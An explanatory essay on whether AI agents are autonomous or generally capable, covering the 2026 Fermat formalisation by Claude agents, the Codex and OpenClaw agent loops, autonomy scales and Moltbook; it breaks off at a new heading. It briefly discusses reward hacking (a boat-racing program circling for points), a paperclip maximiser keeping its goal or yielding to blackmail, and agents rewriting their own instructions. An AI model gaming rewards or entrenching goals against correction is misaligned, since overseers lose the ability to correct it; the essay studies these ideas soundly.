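# Apparent autonomy in AI systems and the line between narrow and general capability

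## The claims in dispute and the background they need

AI systems in 2026 can work for days with little human input, producing text full of plans, doubts and apparent satisfaction. Some of their makers describe them as generally intelligent, or close to it. The argument over such descriptions involves two distinctions. The first is between a system that acts on its own account and one that only seems to. The second is between narrow capability, which is competence at only one task or a small, fixed family of tasks, and general capability, which is competence across many unlike tasks or the ability to acquire it. Both distinctions matter to the larger claim that AI will bring about a technological singularity.

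In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set dozens of Claude agents to work in parallel on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a community effort to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. People expected the translation to take years. The agents finished a translation in eleven days, writing about 13 million lines of Lean and proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

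According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day record of the run, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and no code beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's for errors, estimated how long each part would take and abandoned approaches that failed. On the fifth morning, the agents' shared plan still had one to three weeks set aside for the rest of one major component, and they completed it that evening. When the final theorem's status changed to "proved", one agent wrote "Historic moment (modulo re-check)" in its reasoning log. A colleague then asked in the team's chat whether the whole thing was done, and an agent drafted a reply saying that an independent recheck was still to come.

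The agents built on existing work, following a published simplification of Wiles's argument and adapting 106 files from earlier human projects. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a Columbia University group's platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which.

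Another eleven-day job from the same year shows that elapsed time is a poor measure of how much a system did unaided. In May, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, the widely used tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The code ran to 535,496 lines. Sumner (2026) recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he chose the goal and the method, spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and tried the rules on three files before running the agents on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents were disrupting one another's work, so he had the offending commands banned. For most of the eleven days, he read the output and had Claude revise the process whenever something went wrong.

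Cases like these raise three questions, the first of which is whose goals the systems follow. The word "autonomous" can refer to two properties here. Operational independence is how much of a task a system carries out without human input, whoever set the task. The origin of goals is where the system's aims come from, whether from its designers, its user, its training, or its own revision of them. The Fermat agents had a great deal of operational independence and chose thousands of sub-goals, but every sub-goal served a target that a person had typed in. Appearances can also mislead about both properties at once. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network populated by more than a million AI agents, caught the public's attention. Security researchers then found that humans were directing most of the activity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats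 the episode as a warning about how easily claims about agents go beyond the evidence.

Anthropic used a general-purpose research model rather than a specialised theorem prover, which counts in favour of the ability being general. But the task was to formalise a known proof, in a domain where software can check every step, which counts against it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports the view of a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task, who thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

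Another question in dispute is whether any of this points to a singularity, a hypothesised period in which AI helps develop better AI, which then helps more, until progress becomes so fast that it causes a break in human history. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement. Nobody has observed such a period, so the case for it rests on an argument about where present systems lead.

### How a present-day system is made and run

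All three questions depend on what these systems are, which the term "an AI" leaves vague. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes their development in stages. The central component is the model, a neural network made of layers of simple connected units, with numbers called weights that set the strength of each connection. In pretraining, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. During this phase, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the same input would yield a better prediction. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task.

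Post-training shapes how that base model behaves. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger models and more pretraining, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The people who pick the examples and design the rewards influence the system's behaviour long before any user types a request, which bears on the question of whose goals it follows.

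A trained model does nothing until a program sends it an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore separates the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The most important part of the system here is the harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, stores its memory, gives it tools and controls when it runs. An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so that it chooses actions, receives the results and continues toward a goal.

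The loop is simple enough to follow by hand. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the version inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's documentation. The steps are:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
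2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to read the documentation file.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again with the longer prompt.
4. When the model produces a message for the user with no further tool request, the loop stops and control returns to the user.

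A single request can set off hundreds of these tool calls. Codex sends the whole history back to the model each time, so the continuity of a long session comes from a growing text file that the harness maintains. An agent that "works for hours" is a model answering the same kind of query repeatedly, each time with a longer record of the session so far.

The Fermat run added a coordination layer because dozens of such loops had to share one project. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia, attributes the early failures to the lack of this layer. It says the proof was too large and interconnected for any single agent, and that without a shared map the agents lost their place and duplicated work. This diagnosis comes from the platform's own side, but it agrees with Anthropic's account. Part of the system's apparent persistence therefore comes from bookkeeping software that people designed. The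 model's ability also matters, because a weak model using the same software would have proved very few theorems.

### Where "narrow AI" and "AGI" came from

The terms used in this dispute are older than the systems it concerns. During the 1990s AI was in one of its periodic slumps, and the respectable course was to write programs for single tasks such as playing chess or recognising speech. Some researchers wanted to return to the field's original ambition of building real thinking machines. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that if you talked about such machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". The futurist Ray Kurzweil called the single-task programs "narrow AI" and the larger aim "strong AI".

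Goertzel explains in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to AI with broad capabilities at or above the human level. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but preferred it to "strong AI", which implied that other AI was "weak". That seemed needlessly insulting when applied to a chess program as good as Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they had minds really have them. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had written of artificial general intelligence in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers.

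Researchers first used "AGI" to tell colleagues what they were trying to build, and no one needed the term to decide whether a given machine qualified. Goertzel himself has doubts about the word "general," because every real system will have limits and handle some kinds of problem better than others. On that view, generality comes in degrees, and any sharp line between narrow and general is a matter of convention.

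The term AGI is now treated as far more important than its promoters considered it. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the release of its Astra model. Musser points out that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he could not do himself, and that it has no creative spark.

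### Autonomy, generality and consciousness

It is easy to find machines that have some but not all of autonomy, generality and intelligence, though people often conflate the three. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a robotic lawn mower, which is highly autonomous but has neither generality nor much intelligence. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and highly competent but still narrow. Skill is also separate from breadth. Musser compares a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

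An agent's autonomy can change while its model stays the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without the user's involvement, and treats it as something a designer can set independently of capability. In Codex, for example, the standing prompt includes instructions on when to ask the user's permission before running a command, and the user can change these through a setting. Doing so makes the agent more or less autonomous without changing the model's weights.

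Consciousness, meaning whether a system has any experience at all, is a separate question. It enters the debate partly because people use terms loosely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean either superhuman intelligence or a machine with a soul. The other three questions can be answered without settling whether a system has experience. Researchers can trace the Fermat agents' instructions and training to find out whose goals the agents pursued, give the model other tasks to find out how general its ability is, and measure the pace of research to find out whether AI is speeding up its own development. The agents' exclamations of triumph at the end of the run do not help answer any of these questions. They are also not a fair sample of the logs, because Claude itself chose most of the excerpts that Anthropic published, focusing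 on important moments and notable reactions.

### The chain of reasoning

With those terms in place, the route from present systems to a singularity has three links:

1. AI systems now act by themselves.
2. Their ability is general.
3. Therefore they will improve themselves without limit.

On the first link, the sceptic looks at where goals come from. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy, argues in Georgia Tech's summary of his research that AI is always directed or trained toward a goal. He blames the reward structure for the behaviour of a program in a boat-racing game that circled the course for points instead of finishing. The defender looks at how independently a system operates, and replies that one which picks its own steps for eleven days acts by itself in the sense that matters for its effects, whoever set its goal. Both can be right because they use "by themselves" differently.

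The disagreement over generality is harder to resolve. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, denies that today's machines qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet to learn. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that general intelligence has arrived. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they describe three tiers of evidence and hold that leading language models already pass the first two, conversation and expert-level problem solving. The third is revolutionary discovery. The two positions rest on different kinds of criteria for AGI, since Bach is judging how a system learns and Chen and colleagues are judging what it can do.

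The last step in the argument needs the most support, because it infers unlimited future growth from two claims about the present. Mueller objects that the size and computing power of any machine have limits, and that a data centre depends on people for its power and upkeep. A defender can answer that the feedback has already begun, citing OpenAI's description of GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". But that description is evidence only that models can help with their own development. Unlimited growth would also require the rounds of help to keep getting larger or faster.

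## What it means to call an AI system autonomous

AI researchers have no standard definition of "agent", and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s. Companies that sell agents also define them differently. OpenAI defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The first definition emphasizes working without a supervisor, and the second emphasizes choosing the steps. Most people would call a system autonomous if it fitted either definition, but neither requires the system to have chosen its task.

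Philosophers usually set a higher standard for autonomy. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and for Kant an autonomous being gives itself the law it acts on. In *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Wheeler holds that a fully autonomous agent must form its own life-plan and modify it in light of experience and evidence. A self-driving car doesn't do this, but people call it autonomous in what Wheeler describes as a milder sense, because they have handed control of the driving to it.

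The word therefore covers at least four things:

- Acting without supervision: the system runs without a person watching or stepping in.
- Choosing the means: the system works out for itself how to reach a goal.
- Choosing the goal: the system decides what to pursue in the first place.
- Revising goals for reasons: the system changes or drops an end goal because of something it has learnt or worked out, and not because someone edited the goal or a component failed.

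Operational independence concerns supervision and means, while the origin of goals concerns who chooses the goal and what can change it. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes roughly the same two-way distinction, between "weak" autonomy, choosing actions under goals that someone else has defined, and "strong" autonomy, setting one's own goals and values. The finer division into four properties is useful because real systems can have one property without the ones most closely related to it.

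| | Acts without supervision | Chooses the means | Chooses the goal | Revises goals for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for years | No: it has one fixed response | No: someone sets the temperature | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, during a game | Yes: it selects every move | No: its designers made winning the goal | No |
| Coding agent | Yes, for hours or days, within its permissions | Yes: it makes plans, picks tools and sets sub-goals | Mostly no: a user sets the task, but vague requests leave gaps that it fills | Sub-goals yes, end goals disputed |
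| Human employee | Partly: a manager reviews the work | Yes, within the employer's rules | Partly: the employer sets tasks, the person chose the job | Yes: the person can decide the work is wrong and resign |

A thermostat needs less supervision than an employee, so supervision alone is a poor guide to autonomy in the philosophical sense. A system can also have great freedom in how it pursues a goal while the goal itself stays fixed. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe how AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Although it could not choose whether to play for a win, its developers say that it played better as they took away human input and that it found entirely new moves.

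The boundary between means and goals is blurrier for a coding agent or a personal assistant. Chai and Railton imagine an agent whose user asks it to find and buy a cinema ticket for a given evening. The agent recalls which films the user tends to like, checks reviews and showtimes, and buys a ticket. One could say that it chose the means to a goal (a pleasant evening) or that it chose the goal (this film) within limits the user set. Any request leaves something open, and the more it leaves open, the more of the goal the agent supplies, so "mostly no" is a fairer entry in the table than "no". In Chai and Railton's summary, people still specify most of the goals of present systems, which are free to choose sub-goals and plans.

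### What the scales of autonomy measure

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. The best-known descendant is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars, whose six levels run from a driver who does everything to a car that needs no driver under any conditions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts that scale to AI agents in general and defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The "principal" in its levels is whoever the system acts for, usually a person or a group.

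| Level | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 No autonomy | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1 Restricted | Carries out a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2 Partial | Carries out a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
| A.3 Intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
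| A.4 High | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances do not hold |
| A.5 Full | Performs all tasks | Exercises no oversight or control |

Every level describes how work is divided between the system and its principal, regardless of where the task comes from. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, at intermediate autonomy because it plays without oversight but people start and end its games. They give the same grade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 model that could operate a web browser, and place ChatGPT-3.5 one level lower. A Waymo self-driving car gets the highest grade of the four, even though its passenger tells it where to go.

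Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cover the choice of means mainly in a second scale, which grades goal complexity. It starts with systems that pursue one goal directly and rises to systems that break a hard goal into many sub-goals and balance them against one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Waymo car are at this latter level, one below the top, and AlphaGo is two levels below them. The top level is for agents that generate their own goal structures without limit and can also interpret underspecified objectives. These two abilities are an awkward pairing, because coding agents routinely interpret vague instructions without coming close to choosing their own ultimate goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add in a note that a top-level system could reformulate its goals when its environment changes. But a change in environment is not in itself a reason to think the old goal was bad, so revising goals for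 reasons has no clear place on either scale.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrates how an agent's autonomy can increase while its task stays the same. It applies its five levels, each named for the user's role, to one request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. At the lowest level, the user is an "operator" who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms. A "collaborator" edits the agent's draft plan and divides the work with it. A "consultant" leaves the planning to the agent and answers its questions about direction. An "approver" hears from the agent only when it needs permission for an action that carries a specified risk. At the highest level, an "observer" can do little more than watch.

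The same work separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it counts as highly autonomous if it processes sums all day without supervision. These definitions are sensible for deciding how closely to monitor a product, but they mislead readers who take "fully autonomous" to mean that a machine has its own agenda. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn against building fully autonomous systems, except under strict conditions, because the principal would lose control. Their concern is the lack of oversight, so the warning would apply equally to a system that pursued exactly the goal its principal gave it.

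An older scheme, which Wheeler takes from the philosopher Margaret Boden, tries to grade the origin of a system's behaviour. Boden proposed that autonomy increases with how far a system's own experience has shaped its inner mechanisms, how far those mechanisms arose within the system without a designer imposing them, and how far the system can reflect on them and change them. A machine can have some of each. In a well-known computer simulation, virtual birds follow three local rules about distance and speed and form a flock that stays together around obstacles, although none of the rules is about flocks. Wheeler points out that such self-organisation also occurs in chemical reactions and slime moulds, so it cannot be sufficient for autonomy. Boden's measures also don't cover the capacity to form a life-plan and rethink it.

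### The argument that machine autonomy is only apparent

Sceptics can accept everything in the table's first two columns, on supervision and means, and still deny that the machine is autonomous. Milton Mueller argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, that someone has to tell a machine what to pursue. Sometimes a system learns to pursue something its designers did not intend, as the boat-racing program did when it circled for points. Mueller considers this ordinary misspecification, in which people described what they wanted badly and can correct the description.

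*Bridging the Gap* (2025), a paper on what AI lacks compared with biological minds, states that goals exist in current systems only as prompts, reward functions or task specifications, and that the systems cannot generate, adjust or abandon goals by their own evaluation. This is wrong about sub-goals, since the Fermat agents dropped failing approaches and adopted new ones, but it does fit the agents' end goal, which a person had set.

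To conclude from this that the autonomy is "only apparent", Mueller must assume that a goal that comes from other people cannot be the system's own, and that misspecification is only a fault in the instructions. The second assumption is plausible when the designers can point to the line in the reward that caused the trouble. It is less plausible as a general rule, because nobody told the boat program to circle, and calling the result the designers' mistake establishes who is responsible but not what the program was pursuing. That people can correct the goal proves little either way, because employees and children have goals of their own even though managers and parents correct them.

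Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who has worked on robot control since the 1990s, doubts the idea of a machine that determines its own behaviour. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, slides for a 2026 talk, she calls it "probably a total anthropomorphic myth". She divides a chatbot companion into a base model derived from human culture, guardrails that a company designed and trained, a memory specific to the user, and the user. Her diagram has no separate part for an independent self. Bryson also reports a pilot study with humanoid robots in which people who could see the robot's workings understood it better and judged it less autonomous. So some of the impression of autonomy comes from not knowing the mechanism. But the study measured observers' judgments, and a detailed enough account of a person's brain might also make that person seem less free.

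The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger makes a more ambitious argument, because he offers a positive account of what makes a goal a system's own. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) starts from autopoiesis, the capacity of a living thing to manufacture itself. A cell's metabolism produces proteins, fats and nucleic acids, which fold and assemble into working parts only in the cell's regulated internal fluid. The regulation depends on transport through a membrane, and metabolism also makes the membrane and its transporters. Each process constrains the others and depends on them, so the parts collectively produce one another.

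Simply by existing, a system like that has the goal of continuing to exist, which nobody assigned to it. To succeed, it must also act in ways that suit its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims toward food. Jaeger calls this natural agency. It requires no thought or intention, and he finds it in every organism but in no algorithm. He grants that a program can have a degree of autonomy, because it can select among tasks without direct human intervention, but it always acts on behalf of someone who supplied its instructions, objective, data and computing environment. For a language model, the objective may be as abstract as completing phrases using patterns found in a very large body of text, and Jaeger thinks this generality misleads people into seeing a free agent. Since his definition of general intelligence includes setting and adjusting one's own goals, his argument also rules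 out AGI.

Jaeger anticipates the suggestion that programmers could add self-production to software. He accepts that researchers have simulated self-producing processes for decades, but replies that no method now used in AI works that way, however large the models become. He also makes a stronger claim, that such a simulation would be extremely unlikely to count as alive, and supports it with two further arguments. The first, from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and his successors, is that no algorithm can capture everything an organism might do. The second is that computers keep software separate from hardware by design, whereas a cell's genetic "software" builds the machinery that reads it. If both arguments fail, there is still a difference between organisms and today's computers, but no proof that it must last.

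Jaeger's argument also shows less about autonomy than it first appears to. Even bacteria have natural agency, but they cannot revise their goals for reasons, which is the capacity that most clearly separates the employee from the thermostat. Many human goals, such as proving a theorem, also have no obvious tie to survival. Jaeger can reply that such goals arise only in beings that already have something at stake in continuing to exist, but his case depends on assuming this link between staying alive and having any goals at all. Chai and Railton see no need for that assumption. They compare a sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place on the reef to anchor, with a robot vacuum that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up. They see little reason not to call both of them agents, provided their limits are kept in mind.

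### Human goals also come from outside

People would have hardly any goals of their own if goals that came from outside did not count. Evolution gave them hunger and fear, and according to Chai and Railton they acquire most of their other goals through social learning. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) makes a similar point about free will, observing that courts do not require people to have controlled all the causes that formed their personality and preferences. No one has such control, so if courts required it, nobody would be responsible for anything. A judge distinguishes a planned crime from harm done while sleepwalking by looking at what the defendant could choose and control at the time.

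Wheeler draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to make a similar point about control in the present. An agent can control something without controlling every force that acts on it. A footballer can bend a free kick into the goal without having any power over the wind, and may use the wind to do it.

This reply refutes the premise that borrowed goals cannot be one's own. Sceptics could use a stronger premise, that a machine's goal stays under someone else's control after it has been set. A user can change a coding agent's goal in seconds by typing a sentence, whereas no one can rewrite a person's ambitions that way once her upbringing has ended. This is a real difference between present agents and adults, but it is a matter of degree and results from how people have set these agents up. Developers could reduce it by giving an agent instructions that nobody may alter, so it does not show that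 machines can never have goals of their own.

The comparison with human upbringing does not affect Jaeger's argument. He agrees that natural selection shaped what organisms do, but he argues that an organism's basic goal consists in the way its parts now sustain one another, whatever history produced them, and that a program has nothing equivalent. To answer him, one has to deny that goals need such a basis.

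### Prediction as the test

Dennett calls the practice of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". For example, the quickest way to guess a chess engine's next move is to ask which move would help it win, while tracing the electrical states of its processor would be hopeless. Dennett denies that there is any further fact to discover about whether such a system has beliefs. In his view, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", in the words that List quotes, is by definition an intentional system, regardless of who built it or whether it is alive. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) also quotes Dennett as saying that such a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

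List thinks many readers will object that this seems to make agency depend on the observer. He keeps the method but asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent, as economists and historians do when they explain people's behaviour through their choices. He then sets three conditions for free will. The system must act on something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternative courses of action open to it, and those beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. He does not claim that any current system meets these conditions. He also argues that an underlying mechanism that looks mindless does not count against a machine, because human cells are mindless mechanisms too.

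Applying the stance to language models is harder than applying it to animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses the case of a dog near unattended food to explain why. Observers are fairly sure what the dog wants, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, they are unsure what it believes and what it wants, if it wants anything, so many combinations of beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour. In a conversation the model only talks, so observers also cannot compare its words with its actions. Chai and Railton note that people's behaviour is also consistent with more than one set of beliefs and preferences, and that people manage to understand one another anyway. This is only partly reassuring, because people can assume a shared biology when they guess at each other's motives.

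A coding agent is an easier case than a chatbot because it acts on files as well as talking, and its instructions supply the desire that was missing in the chatbot's case. Someone who knows that the agent is trying to make a program pass its tests can predict much of what it will do next. By Dennett's standard, the agent then really has that goal, and the claim that its goal-directedness is merely apparent fails. But the goal came from the user, and Dennett's test was never meant to show that a system chose its own goals. The test therefore answers a sceptic who says the agent has no goals, but not one who says it has only the goals we gave it.

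### Whether a machine could change its final goal

The remaining possibility is that a machine starts with an assigned goal and later replaces it. Many writers on advanced AI have thought this impossible for a rational agent. They argue that such an agent has a final goal, for whose sake it does everything else, and judges every possible action by how well the action serves that goal. Abandoning the goal would almost always serve it badly, so the agent will keep it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates this "goal integrity" with an imaginary superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible. When prompted to consider whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal, it judges by how many paperclips would result.

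The same work describes an exception. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its final goal and blackmails it into adopting another. If giving in would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the maximiser's own goal gives it a reason to abandon that goal. Whether the exception holds depends on one's view of how rational agents should respond to threats. It seems to fail under functional decision theory, a recent account of rational choice on which an agent can make itself immune to such blackmail. Even if the exception holds, the agent changes its goal under duress, without finding fault with the old one.

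In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that an artificial agent could in principle change its final goal because it had come to understand the world differently. He does not claim that anyone can build such an agent now. His first argument is that an agent has to interpret its goal using what it knows, and what it knows changes. For example, an agent told to make paperclips might decide that an object is no longer a paperclip in a universe where all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, has been turned into paperclips. That agent would behave very differently from one that kept converting everything into paperclips, although the wording of its goal had stayed the same.

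Totschnig's second argument is that a machine with a truly general understanding would know that a goal has authority only if some value justifies it, and would drop the goal "make paperclips" on finding that no value did. This is the weakest point in his case, because understanding that a goal lacks justification is different from being moved to drop it. A defender of goal integrity can say that the paperclip maker would understand the point perfectly and carry on. Totschnig needs the premise that this kind of understanding also motivates, while his opponents need the premise that an agent's beliefs and final goals are independent of each other.

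The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) replied to Totschnig the same year in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. She agrees that machines may well change their goals but gives more mundane reasons. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so it may take an action that alters its goal without foreseeing the effect. Practical systems also won't always pick the action with the highest expected value, because calculating that takes too long or because a safer option is preferable. These points weaken the case for goal integrity, which assumes a near-perfect reasoner. However, they do not show that a machine can change its goal for a reason, as Totschnig's argument requires, because the goal changes Dennis describes are accidental.

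Dennis also questions whether full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. A machine with the fixed aim of serving humanity might take up paperclip-making as a means, then stop once there were enough paperclips. It would adopt and drop projects as flexibly as most people do, and Dennis thinks many people would call it fully autonomous. She expects Totschnig would disagree because the machine's final goal never changes. She adds that AI had no widely agreed mechanism for a system to add new goals of its own.

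Both sides of that exchange had in mind an agent with an explicit utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every outcome. The language-model agents of 2026 do not fit this description well. In the Codex loop, the end goal is a passage of text in the prompt, and the model's trained dispositions determine what it does with that text. So the argument for goal integrity does not show that these agents must keep their goals, nor does Totschnig's argument show that they reconsider them.

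Suppose a coding agent is halfway through a job when it reads a file revealing that the software will be used to defraud pensioners, so it stops and explains why. The user never told it to stop in such a case. Mueller would say that the developers did, by training the model to refuse such work. Dennett would accept that the agent stopped out of concern about fraud if that concern predicted its behaviour across many different cases, including ones it wasn't trained on. An employee who resigned after reading the same file would be acting on a conscience that she got largely from her parents and teachers. A sceptic who accepts her reason but rejects the agent's has to point to a difference other than where their values came from, such as the fact that only the employee is alive, which is the difference Jaeger appeals to, or that the developers can still retrain the agent to finish the job.

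## How agent software produces self-directed activity

In the fraud example, a user had given the agent a job. Other agents seem to start by themselves, sending messages nobody asked for or posting on a website while their owners sleep. OpenClaw, a well-known example, is an open-source harness that runs a language model as a personal assistant on the user's own computer. The agents on Moltbook, the social network mentioned earlier, ran on OpenClaw, so looking at one cycle of the software explains much of what happened there.

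### One cycle of an agent

The model cannot start itself, because it does not run between queries. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide to the software from the research group Bau Lab, lists three triggers for a query: an incoming message, a scheduled job, and a "heartbeat", a timer that goes off about every thirty minutes whether or not anything has happened. The harness's designers built these triggers and chose the default interval. The user can change the interval or turn the timer off. The user must also leave a computer running, so freeCodeCamp lists "a machine that stays on" among the things an OpenClaw user needs.

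Once a trigger fires, the harness assembles the text that the model will receive. Much of this text comes from plain text files that contain a description of the agent's personality, general instructions, notes on the available tools and a memory of earlier sessions. The designers supply default versions, which the user can rewrite in ordinary English. On a heartbeat, the harness adds a standing message, formatted as if the user had just typed it. In one default version, this message is a request to consider outstanding tasks and to check up on "your human" occasionally during the day. An owner who then receives a friendly enquiry may think the assistant was wondering about him, although it was following the designers' request to check up on him.

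The model then determines whether to act and what to write, within limits that designers and users set by deciding which tools exist and which need permission. It calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, the software picks one based on those probabilities, and this repeats until the fragments form a reply or a request to use a tool.

When a heartbeat wakes the model, there is often nothing to do. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the model should then reply with a fixed code meaning that nothing needs attention, and the harness discards the reply. A thirty-minute timer wakes the model 48 times a day, but the user might notice only one or two of these wakings because the rest leave no message in the chat. As a result, an agent on a timer seems to speak up when something occurs to it.

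The model's weights do not change during use, so anything that lasts has to be saved in a file. The harness saves a transcript, and the model can add notes to its memory. The model chooses much of what to note, the designers choose which files the harness loads next time, and the user can edit or delete any of them. For example, an agent might read a post about a new religion and note in its memory that it has converted. Each time the harness starts the model again, it loads that note, and the model will probably write as a convert, perhaps for weeks, although the conviction is stored only as one sentence in a text file.

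If the user also lets the model edit the file that describes its personality, the model can rewrite part of its own standing instructions. Bau Lab calls such agents "self-adapting". This is the closest any part of the loop comes to a system revising its own goals, but the user can reverse the changes by editing the file in a text editor.

A run stops when the model makes no more tool calls, as in the Codex loop. It can also stop because the agent needs permission, the user interrupts, or the run reaches a limit that the designers or the user set. The heartbeat, however, continues until someone switches it off. An OpenClaw agent that has been "active for a month" has therefore had many hundreds of short runs, linked by its files.

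Coding agents now have similar mechanisms. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists Claude Code commands for setting a goal, repeating a job in a loop and scheduling a job for later, and comparable modes in Codex. At the most autonomous end of Osmani's range, a coordinating program turns jobs from a backlog or schedule into continuous work, and people step in only when something fails. The user switches these features on, and the agent can then go from job to job without anyone asking it to.

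### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. The site gave each agent a file of instructions that set a minimum of four hours between visits and suggested topics, such as life as an AI agent or something the agent had helped its human with that day. At each visit, the agent browsed the site and decided whether to post or comment.

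*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days and were producing nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. Some debated whether they were conscious. On 29 January one account announced that the Church of Molt was open, with 63 seats for prophets remaining, and Crustafarianism, a religion of claws and moulting, spread from that announcement. Other agents declared humanity obsolete, promoted cryptocurrencies or seemed to be devising a private language.

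Screenshots spread quickly. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former AI director, called it "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent". A cryptocurrency rose 1,800% on the idea that the machines had become sentient. In *Fortune*, Kahn (2026) compared the reaction to an earlier scare over Facebook bots that had supposedly built a secret language (*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*).

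Li recounts that researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and that its claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, roughly 88 agents each. The news site 404 Media found that a person could post directly as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site, so those screenshots are not evidence of self-directed activity. The Wiz and 404 Media findings are less decisive. They show that people could have written any given post, but not how many posts people did write, since someone who owns 88 agents may leave them all to run on their own.

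### Li's timing method

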